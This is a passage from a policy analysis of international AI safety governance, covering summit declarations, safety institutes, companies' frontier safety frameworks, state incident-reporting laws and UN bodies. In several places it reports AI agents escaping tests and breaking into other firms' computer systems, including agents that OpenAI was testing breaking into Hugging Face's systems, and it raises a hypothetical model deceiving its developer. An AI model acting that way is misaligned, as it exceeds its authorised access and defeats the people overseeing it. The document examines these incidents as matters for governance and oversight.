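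Suppose a company discovers that one of its AI agents has escaped from a test and broken into another firm's computers. This is realistic, since BetaKit notes that rogue agents have tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. The company wants three weeks to investigate before it tells anyone. The declaration does not clearly rule out the delay, because it sets no deadline, does not define a serious incident and names nobody to receive the report. The other signatories could call the delay untimely, and the company could disagree.

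Governments accepted one duty that outsiders can check fairly easily. They commit to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. A new channel in Canada or Bahrain that referred to the declaration would be better evidence of uptake than one in France, Finland or the Netherlands, where EU law already protects many whistleblowers. On liability, policy makers only recognize the need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

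Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's communiqué contains no timetable or sanctions. Stanciuc notes that the text sets no shared risk limits and reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organization, considers it too weak. The missing limits matter more than the missing sanctions, because penalties would do little if the signatories had not agreed on what to penalize.

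Companies can easily keep the declaration even when others have not signed. A company can install a shutdown mechanism or publish test results without losing much to Google or DeepSeek, and the mechanism protects the company as well as everyone else. But the declaration does little about competition, because no company promised to delay a model and so none needed assurance that a rival would do the same.

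### The institutes, their network and the safety report

The summits left behind institutions as well as texts, and the institutions have arguably had more effect. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States announced government institutes to study and test advanced AI. Other countries followed, and the institutes formed an international network in 2024. Governments also backed the International AI Safety Report, a regular scientific review of AI's capabilities and risks chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

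The Bletchley Declaration did not create the first two institutes. The British government had set up a taskforce of AI researchers months earlier, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a week before the summit that it would become an institute. Kamala Harris, then vice president, announced the American one as the summit opened, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Both governments would probably have built something similar without the declaration. Preparing for the summit may have hurried them, since leaders like to arrive with something to announce.

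The summits had more influence on the network. Along with their declaration, the leaders at Seoul adopted a statement of intent to cooperate on safety science. The network first met in San Francisco that November, and its founding members were nearly the same as the signatories. Institutes with similar problems might have started exchanging methods anyway, but probably in pairs and more slowly. South Korea's government, which had just hosted an AI summit and would have found it awkward not to have an institute, opened one in the same month as the San Francisco meeting.

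Of the summits' outcomes, the International AI Safety Report is the one most plausibly attributable to them. The governments at Bletchley agreed to support it, though in a statement by the British chair that was separate from the declaration. Its editions have followed the summit calendar, with an interim version before Seoul, the first full report shortly before the Paris summit of 2025 and the second before New Delhi. The United Nations has since created its own scientific panel, so some international assessment would probably have appeared eventually even without the summits. The report gives governments a common account of the evidence, but it is much harder to identify a decision that a government or company made because of it.

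These institutions have proved more durable than the agreement that surrounded them. The Trump administration refused to sign the 2025 Paris text but kept the American institute under a new name. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the network is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The word "safety" is gone from all three names, but the technical work has continued. The signatories of November 2026 recognize the network's role in making test results comparable, and Libnanews reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered his institute's expertise at the meeting. One of these bodies will probably build the declaration's repository, if it is ever built.

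### Consensus and what it cost

Supporters of the summits can point to the growing number of governments involved, from 28 at Bletchley to about 90 endorsements at New Delhi. Critics reply that the organizers gained the extra signatures by dropping the subject the series was created to discuss.

The summits did change subject between Bletchley and Paris. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes the 2025 Paris summit as a shift from an exclusive focus on safety to the adoption of AI. RUSI, a British defence think tank, warned afterwards of an "AI safety winter", in which political attention to the most serious risks would fade. It found some encouragement in the research presented at side events, in European work on rules for advanced models, and even in Britain's refusal to sign. eTrade for all agrees that the Bletchley approach had ended but sees this partly as a correction, because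 the Paris statement gave more attention to jobs, consumer protection and concentrated markets. Governments that worry more about those problems than about runaway AI had some reason to feel that Bletchley was not about their concerns.

The number of signatories alone does not explain the loss of strong safety language. The Bletchley Declaration had the starkest warning of catastrophe, and both the United States and China endorsed it. The Seoul Declaration had fewer than half as many signatories and milder language. The American position also changed with the election of Donald Trump, who would have been hard to persuade to sign a strong safety text however many other countries had joined. Organizers may also have wanted to talk about investment, since Macron used the 2025 summit to announce a plan for €109 billion of investment in France.

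The critics have a better case about the work on thresholds that stopped. The Bletchley Declaration ruled out nothing, so a later text could hardly have given companies more freedom, but the thresholds that ministers began to discuss in Seoul might have restricted them. When the Paris statement omitted that work, the summit series lost its best chance of producing a limit that companies could recognize.

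The November 2026 declaration shows a trade-off more plainly. It returned to evaluation and loss of control and named duties for developers, but attracted six states instead of about 90. Some of the states that stayed away were still willing to sign other declarations. Within days, the United States led Japan, Britain, India and six other countries in signing a text on securing AI supply chains, according to UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration*. That text sets up working groups, so it has more follow-up than the Paris one. Governments may find it easier to commit to securing supplies than to overseeing companies they want to see succeed.

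Consensus may extend beyond the signatories. Takaichi's government declined to sign, but she told the meeting that loss of control was a new security challenge and that countries had to work together on it. Few heads of government talked like this three years earlier. The summits may have taught them to describe the problem this way, but the incidents in which AI agents broke into real computer systems probably did more to persuade them. A meeting like the one in November might have followed those incidents even if the Bletchley summit had never happened.

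### Geneva and its competitors

Switzerland is due to host the next full summit in Geneva in 2027. Takaichi also wants Japan to hold an AI summit soon, and Macron had already supported the idea when they met in April 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Burnham intends to put AI near the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The G20 has an advantage over the November meeting because China and the United States are both members, but a third or fourth declaration in one year would be less likely to stand out.

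The November signatories could still use the Geneva meeting, because their declaration has no meeting of its own. By then, the six governments should be able to show which whistleblower channels they have opened, and the ten companies should be able to show which test results they have published in a common format. Delegates could also agree on how soon a company must report a serious incident, and to whom. The companies would then have to decide whether to accept a deadline that some of them might miss.

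## Whether AI companies have done what they signed

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a particular document before the next summit, in Paris. This makes their Frontier AI Safety Commitments easier to check than most declarations, because anyone can see whether the document exists, when it appeared and what it covers. It is much harder to tell whether the document changes how a company builds its models.

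The document is a frontier safety framework, in which a company sets out which model capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when they appear. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policies, each signatory had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. It also had to explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, for example by changing the model's behaviour or by guarding its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. If nothing could keep the risks below the thresholds, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model.

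The promise not to deploy gives real direction, since it could stop a company from selling a model it had spent heavily on. But each company chooses its own thresholds. One could set its threshold at a model that helps a biology student make a known pathogen, another at a model that helps a state design a new one, and both would have kept their promise. The signatories agreed to take advice on thresholds from their home governments only "as appropriate". They also reserved the right to change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

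### Ten frameworks from sixteen companies

RUSI pointed out that the programme of the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, included no follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks. Nonprofit groups therefore did most of the checking. One of them, METR, tests AI models for dangerous abilities and keeps a public list of frameworks. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from ten of the original sixteen signatories, though xAI's was only a draft. The December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares what the frameworks contain.

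| Company | First framework | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | May 2024, days before the Seoul summit | Yes | Yes |
| Naver | 2024, after the summit | No | No |
| Meta | February 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | February 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes | Yes |
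| Amazon | February 2025 | Yes | No |
| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | Yes | No |
| Cohere | February 2025 | No | No |

Only six of the sixteen signatories had therefore published both thresholds and conditions for halting development, and the Seoul text called for both.

IBM summarized how it already governed AI, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu AI published nothing. In the UK government's press release from the Seoul summit, Inflection's co-founder, Reid Hoffman, had called the commitments a crucial step in managing the most severe risks. Inflection had by then largely stopped trying to build frontier models, which may explain why it didn't publish anything. That explanation doesn't apply to Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which were still trying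 to build them.

Four more companies joined after the Seoul summit. A later copy of METR's list shows that Magic and Nvidia published frameworks, 01.AI and Minimax did not, and xAI had replaced its draft. In July 2026 Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. Mistral nevertheless signed the Paris declaration that November.

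### What the frameworks leave out

METR's comparison records whether a framework contains an element, which is a low bar. Google wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from hackers as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". The Seoul commitments contain no exception for competitors' behaviour or for cost. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, concluded a week after the Paris summit that most of the sixteen had missed at least one part of what they promised, naming Meta, xAI and Mistral.

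*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, though the paper allows that this may be natural in a field with so little practice. Its more serious criticism, which does not depend on the field's age, is that the commitments were so vague that a reader could not easily predict what a company would decide or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Even if the company is sincere, such a framework fails as a statement of intent because rivals cannot form expectations from it.

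The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies in June 2026. Anthropic's framework received the highest mark, a B-minus. The reviewers noted that thresholds were rarely quantitative and that OpenAI's leaders could overrule the company's safety advisory group. They called xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding because the company had named nobody with the authority to act on them.

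Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the grades penalize open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. These are reasons to treat the letter grades with some caution. Mistral's lack of a framework, however, can be confirmed without sharing the institute's views.

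### The promises of 2023

The White House had collected an earlier set of pledges under President Biden. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. Their eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and helping people recognize images and sound made by AI.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company had a programme to detect insiders who might steal its weights. A company earned a point only if it had itself published adequate evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on about three-quarters of them. The whole team then discussed the rest.

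The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. No company met all 30 indicators.

Protection of model weights had the lowest scores of the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues give its average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, because their text lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points, while their table gives it full marks. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws also scored low, at 34 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

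Some companies may have received these zeros because they didn't disclose what they had done. They had promised public reports on only one of the eight commitments, and a company with good security has reason not to describe it in detail. Some of the high scores are also hard to interpret. Marking AI-made images and sound had the highest average, 92 percent, partly because companies that make neither received full credit. Among the eight companies that do make them, the average was 84 percent. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Wang and colleagues scored this leniently because the White House had never defined what would be enough.

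A high score is also weak evidence that the pledge changed anything. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but a company that wants to sell a model would do this anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than a year to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were companies whose business already fitted the commitments. They recommend that companies report what they did six months after signing, so that others can tell whether their behaviour changed.

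Around the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers made a narrower promise, to let government experts test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The British government knew whether this promise had been kept because it was supposed to receive the access, whereas nobody outside the company could tell whether most of the White House commitments had been kept.

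### Who changed course because of Seoul

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published the first three frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the summit cannot have caused them. METR had introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic issued the first such policy that September. The Seoul pledge mostly described what these leading developers were already doing, and officials and companies at the summit asked the other developers to do the same.

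There is slightly better evidence that the Bletchley summit influenced OpenAI's framework. In an account of its voluntary commitments, OpenAI notes that it published the framework "following the Bletchley summit". It doesn't say that the summit led to the framework, and it could hardly have developed a policy of that kind in the few weeks between them, though the summit may have affected when the framework appeared.

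The timing of the other companies' publications is better evidence of uptake. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their first frameworks or drafts within about a week of one another in early February 2025, just as the deadline arrived. They had different products and were based in three countries, so it is hard to see why they would have picked the same week without the promise they had made in Seoul. xAI's release of an unfinished draft also suggests that it was trying to meet the deadline.

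Some of the companies would soon have needed a similar document anyway. The European Union's AI Act imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models from August 2025, and officials were already drafting the code of practice that explains how to meet them. The Seoul deadline probably brought some frameworks forward by several months and made others more likely. Cohere and G42 were under less pressure from regulators than Microsoft or Amazon, so the pledge may have mattered more to them.

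There is less evidence about what the companies do than about what they publish, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that they had put most of their policies into practice, while the institute lists implementation at OpenAI, Google and xAI as still in progress two years after Seoul. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had used its model widely for a period before outside testing finished. The Seoul signatories had promised to assess risks before deployment, but they left many questions open, including whether use inside the company counts as deployment.

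Companies have held back some of their most capable models. The institute describes how Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a system that found thousands of unknown software flaws and wrote working exploits for them. A framework gives a company's safety staff a document to cite when they argue for such a restriction. But Anthropic also had reason to fear lawsuits, government intervention and attacks on its own customers, so it might have restricted Mythos without one.

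### From pledge to law

Safety frameworks have probably had their most lasting effect through legislation. European and American lawmakers have turned the voluntary frameworks into requirements, much as American health officials made biologists' voluntary precautions a condition of research grants in 1976.

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires each large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer defines the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A company that breaks a promise in its framework can therefore now be in breach of state law, whereas nobody could take a company to court for ignoring the Seoul commitments.

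The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets stricter requirements for thresholds. Companies that sign it agree to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so they cannot set every threshold below what the model already does and then report that nothing has changed. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognized way to show compliance with binding duties under the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined, although the AI Act applies to both.

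The new rules also set deadlines for reporting accidents, which neither the Seoul companies nor the later Paris signatories had accepted.

| | Normal deadline | When people are in imminent danger |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Within the same range |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 24 hours |

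OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. The California and New York laws impose that requirement, though New York's takes effect only in January 2027, according to the legal publisher Mondaq.

Both state laws define critical incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so an AI agent's escape into another firm's computers might not qualify. The escape might still count if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but the company's lawyers would have plenty of room to dispute that. A 72-hour deadline is of little use if the company can spend three weeks deciding whether the incident qualifies.

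It is hard to tell how much of this the pledges caused. The AI Act was nearly finished when the companies met in Seoul, and politicians in California had tried to regulate frontier developers before. But drafters could copy a form that the leading companies already used, and those companies would have struggled to argue that it was unworkable. California's law also has the pledge's main weakness. It requires companies to define thresholds but does not specify where, so a company can set a high one and still comply.

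### Anthropic's retreat from a unilateral pause

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it replaced the policy with version 3.0. Semafor reported that Anthropic made the change to avoid slowing development, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

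There is a reasonable case for this, since a company that holds back alone may lose its customers without making anyone safer. If a company has concluded that it would not keep a promise under those conditions, withdrawing the promise in advance is also more honest, because others may be relying on it.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were not persuaded. One judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute wants the company to restore its pledge. They worry that if each developer may relax its rules when its competitors do, all of them can end up with weaker rules than any would have chosen alone. Anthropic had the strongest reputation for safety in the industry, so its retreat also gave other companies a good excuse to weaken their own rules.

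The new condition also depends on the size of Anthropic's lead, which Anthropic judges for itself. If two companies with this rule were level, neither would have a significant lead, so neither would pause, even if both feared what they were building. The rule would leave them free to race when competition most tempted them to cut corners.

It is debatable whether Anthropic broke its Seoul promise. The signatories said they would not deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, and they made no exception for competition. They also said their approaches might evolve if they gave public reasons, and Anthropic announced its change openly. A critic could reply that this does not allow a company to abandon the central promise. Nobody has the authority to settle the question, so Anthropic's own interpretation prevails.

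Other companies besides Anthropic have changed their pledges. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google has in effect abandoned the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has weakened its own. The companies presumably thought the old wording might one day constrain them, or they would have had little reason to change it. The pledges therefore had some force, but the companies changed those that conflicted with their plans.

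In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also announced, within days of each other, that they supported the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The institute objects that each wants well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under the same verifiable terms. This condition is more sensible than one based on a company's own estimate of its lead, because everyone would give up the same thing. But none of them has said what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide.

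### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. All six companies are American, so Congress could regulate them by law instead.

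OpenAI, one of the signatories, had gone further on 9 September by calling for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. A company in an assurance game has good reason to ask for a law, since a law would also bind its competitors. But OpenAI might also prefer one national law to a growing number of state laws, so its request doesn't prove that it wants to be restrained.

The government may have chosen an accord because it could get one in weeks, whereas Congress might have taken years to pass a law or passed nothing. The White House commitments that companies signed in 2023 were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. The possibility of a law can make a voluntary promise more effective, because companies may comply to show that a law is unnecessary. Trump gave up much of this leverage when he vowed, on the day the accord was signed, never to "stifle" AI.

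The requirement for an auditor could still change what some companies do. In July the Future of Life Institute found that almost no company obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. It reported that Google DeepMind had no formal audit and that xAI had no audit or oversight body. Anthropic had already committed to outside audits, so it could comply with less effort. If Google hires an independent auditor or xAI's board sets up a safety committee, there will be better evidence that companies acted on the accord than there is for most of the 2023 commitments. Much would depend on who chooses the auditor and whether the auditor can publish a critical report.

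Trump said at the signing that he would appoint somebody to oversee the accord. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. If Clayton's job includes the accord, the companies will be able to ask him what counts as an independent audit. The Seoul signatories never had an official to ask. Clayton could not fine a company that ignored his answer, but the federal government buys a lot of AI and could switch to another supplier.

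## What United Nations resolutions and leaders' appeals can set in motion

Unlike the American government, which had legal power over the companies that signed its White House accord, the United Nations has no legal power over any company. It works through its 193 member states, which mostly decide for themselves how far to follow its recommendations. Since March 2024 those states have adopted a series of texts on AI in the General Assembly. In September 2026 some of their leaders issued a separate appeal during the Assembly's annual gathering in New York.

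### What the Assembly and the Security Council can do

Resolutions of the UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote, are recommendations to governments, so a government can ignore one without breaking the law. But the Assembly controls the UN's own affairs and can create a body, appoint its members, pay for it from the UN budget and ask the Secretary-General, the UN's chief official, for reports. It can set up a scientific panel with little more than willing scientists and UN officials, whereas a resolution that urges companies to test their models works only if somebody outside the UN acts on it.

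The Security Council has only 15 members, but its decisions can bind every UN member state, and it can impose sanctions when it finds a threat to international peace. In 2004 it required all states to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar rule on AI would be closer to an order than anything in the summit declarations. However, the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such a rule, and the first two are home to nearly all the leading AI companies.

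The General Assembly adopts many resolutions by consensus, meaning that nobody asks for a vote. A government may dislike much of a resolution and still keep quiet, because forcing a vote it would lose annoys other governments without stopping the resolution. A resolution adopted by vote has the same legal force, but everyone can see who opposed it.

### From general principles to a Panel and a Dialogue

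The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024, on a proposal from the United States. It passed by consensus and emphasized putting people at the centre of AI design and use, according to Wang's *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议* (2026). In July China led a second resolution, on helping developing countries build the capacity to use AI. It was backed by 140 states, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). The United States and China, though rivals, each let the other's resolution pass, which was fairly easy because neither resolution required them to give anything up.

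In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, a broader agreement on digital technology, governments went further and decided to establish a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. They spent most of the following year negotiating what the panel and dialogue would do.

| Text | How it passed | Main subject | What it created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution of March 2024, led by the US | Consensus | Safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development | No new body |
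| Resolution of July 2024, led by China | Consensus | AI capacity in developing countries | No new body |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Consensus | Digital cooperation, including AI | A decision to set up the Panel and the Dialogue |
| Resolution of August 2025 | Consensus | Terms for the Panel and the Dialogue | Both bodies |
| Draft of November 2026, led by Russia | Committee vote, 79 to 57 | Support for both bodies, with an emphasis on developing countries | No new body |

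The Panel and the Dialogue became weaker during the negotiations. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a proposed "Plenary on AI", a General Assembly body that would have met twice a year. It would have discussed the Panel's work, helped choose the committee that appointed the Panel's members, and decided when and where the Dialogue met. The final resolution has no such plenary. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports that the next draft, in early June 2025, gave fewer details about both bodies. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports that three weeks later negotiators made it explicit that the resolution covered only non-military AI.

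The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years and speak for themselves rather than their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. They can therefore report that a safeguard does not work, but they have no mandate to tell a government or company what to do about it.

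The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and others. It lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting.

The Assembly gave the two bodies no new money. It asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions. It required these contributions to be public. Without that requirement, an AI company could secretly fund a body that studies its products.

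### What the two bodies have produced

More than 2,600 people applied to join the Panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Secretary-General chose 40, and the General Assembly appointed them for terms beginning in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States insisted on a vote and lost it by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

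Less than six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution creating these bodies pass without a vote, but that did not mean it agreed with their purpose.

Governments that welcomed the resolution also wanted different things from it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* describes their speeches on the day the resolution passed. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence and the participation of people from outside government. Iraq, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries called the Group of 77 and China, wanted help with building AI capacity and a full part in making the rules. It warned against mistaking the group's flexibility for a compromise on these priorities. The resolution can include both aims, but an official with a limited budget might have to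 choose between them.

Ukraine abstained on the appointments because it objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. Britain asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for handling evidence and disagreements. This was sensible, because outsiders will find it hard to judge a report by 40 people without knowing how the members settled their differences.

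The Panel was at work within months. On 19 June the Assembly held an informal meeting for a briefing on it, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. On 21 September the Panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling" and called for them to be adapted, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. That call comes quite close to a recommendation, although the Panel may not prescribe anything. The Panel was responding partly to an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. It concluded that the incident gave no assurance that people could reliably keep such systems under control, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* reports.

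Estonia and El Salvador co-chaired the first Dialogue, which the Assembly had scheduled for Geneva in 2026, and produced a summary of it. Governments were arguing about that summary by November. It is harder to find a company that has changed a research plan or delayed a model because of the Dialogue or the Panel. The people who have clearly acted on the 2025 resolution are UN officials, diplomats and the scientists who applied to join the Panel.

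### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On the day of the Panel's warning, a group of leaders brought together by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories represent 20 states and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control.

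The signatories made three requests. One was that companies develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to assess the risks. This is the clearest direction in the appeal, since it would rule out releasing an untested model. But testing is mandatory only if somebody can require it, and the signatories did not promise to pass laws requiring it in their own countries, though they could have.

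The signatories also ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. This is the easiest request to check later because the signatories can do it among themselves. Like the Paris declaration that followed in November, the request sets no deadline for reports and does not define a serious incident.

The boldest request is for UN members to "explore creating an international institution", which would not commit them to creating one. The institution would set standards, make verification possible and convene states when an AI system crossed a capability threshold. It could also supply much of the interpretation that the summit texts lack. It would first need agreed thresholds, which ministers at the Seoul summit began to discuss in 2024 but the later summits abandoned.

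The first signatories were more varied than those of most texts about extreme risks from AI. They included Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates as well as Germany, Spain, Canada and Australia. The United States and China did not sign. Neither did the four countries that had hosted the full AI summits (Britain, South Korea, France and India) or the next host, Switzerland. The Call remains open to other leaders.

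Unlike the biologists who paused their own experiments in 1974, the states that signed the Call are mostly asking others to hold back. Few of the leaders who signed had a frontier AI developer in their own country, so they gave up little by signing. But their countries have customers, courts and regulators, and an AI company that wants to sell in Germany or Australia has to follow the law there.

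AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organization in Berlin, argued that the signatories should use these powers now. According to cash.ch, its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said governments were losing control of the companies rather than of the technology. He said a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, but the EU and the United States could already enforce European AI law and laws against hacking, and could hold developers liable. In his view, prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible conduct.

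This objection is strong against the European signatories, because the European Commission both signed the Call and enforces the AI Act. It is less convincing against international talks in general. A government can negotiate while enforcing its own laws, and enforcement in Europe would not stop a Chinese or American company from training a dangerous model at home.

The Future of Life Institute was more sympathetic but also wanted immediate action. In *Statement*, a response to the whole week's events at the UN, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for coordination and listed what every country should do. He wanted governments to license AI systems before development and again before release, make companies and their executives liable for serious harm, and deny market access to companies that fail basic safety requirements. He also wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all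 AI that improves itself. The Call sets no such limit, and The Straits Times points out that it does not propose a slowdown.

Companies were already moving towards what the Call requested, for reasons of their own, so the leaders may have been following as much as leading. Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for frontier AI on 14 September and Anthropic announced a partnership on independent evaluation on 18 September, both before the Call appeared. OpenAI published safety proposals on 21 September, the same day as the Call, and is very unlikely to have written them in response.

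Five states that signed the Call (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) also signed the Paris declaration seven weeks later. Testing by qualified independent evaluators appears in both texts, so the Call may have helped to put it on the agenda in Paris. But the Paris declaration dropped the word "mandatory", and the companies that signed it accepted such testing only "where appropriate". The five governments accepted this weaker wording when companies had to sign as well.

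### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

Two days after the Call, the Security Council heard from AI executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. The Council had first met on AI risks in 2023 and met on them again in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the 2026 meeting, and Yoshua Bengio spoke for the scientists. The Korea Times describes Bengio as a co-chair of the Panel, while The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) describes him as a vice-chair.

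Amodei made the most specific requests, which Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) lists as agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify compliance, and international reporting of serious incidents. Altman said laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments accountable to their people should help shape them. Delangue, whose company had been the victim of OpenAI's agents, was less worried about powerful AI itself than about its unequal distribution between attackers and defenders, large companies and everyone else, and strong and weak states.

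The Council could probably do the most about biological weapons. Its 2004 rule already requires states to stop private groups from acquiring them, however they go about it, and all five permanent members have reason to fear a terrorist with a new disease. A further resolution might require states to make AI developers test for this danger.

A general system of standards and verification looks much less likely. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and said governments should build their own expertise and share good practice. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency procedures and cooperation across borders. Either country could veto a Council resolution. Meanwhile, the two governments had been discussing the most practical measure outside the Council, a way to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

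Press accounts of the meeting describe speeches but no decision. It may still have added to common knowledge, because two leading American developers publicly asked for international standards in front of governments and each other. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, used their statements to argue that governments could not leave it to technology companies to prevent disasters. Altman also told the Council that OpenAI had previously slowed development on its own because of safety concerns. This claim was more informative than a general warning because outsiders can look for a change in OpenAI's schedule.

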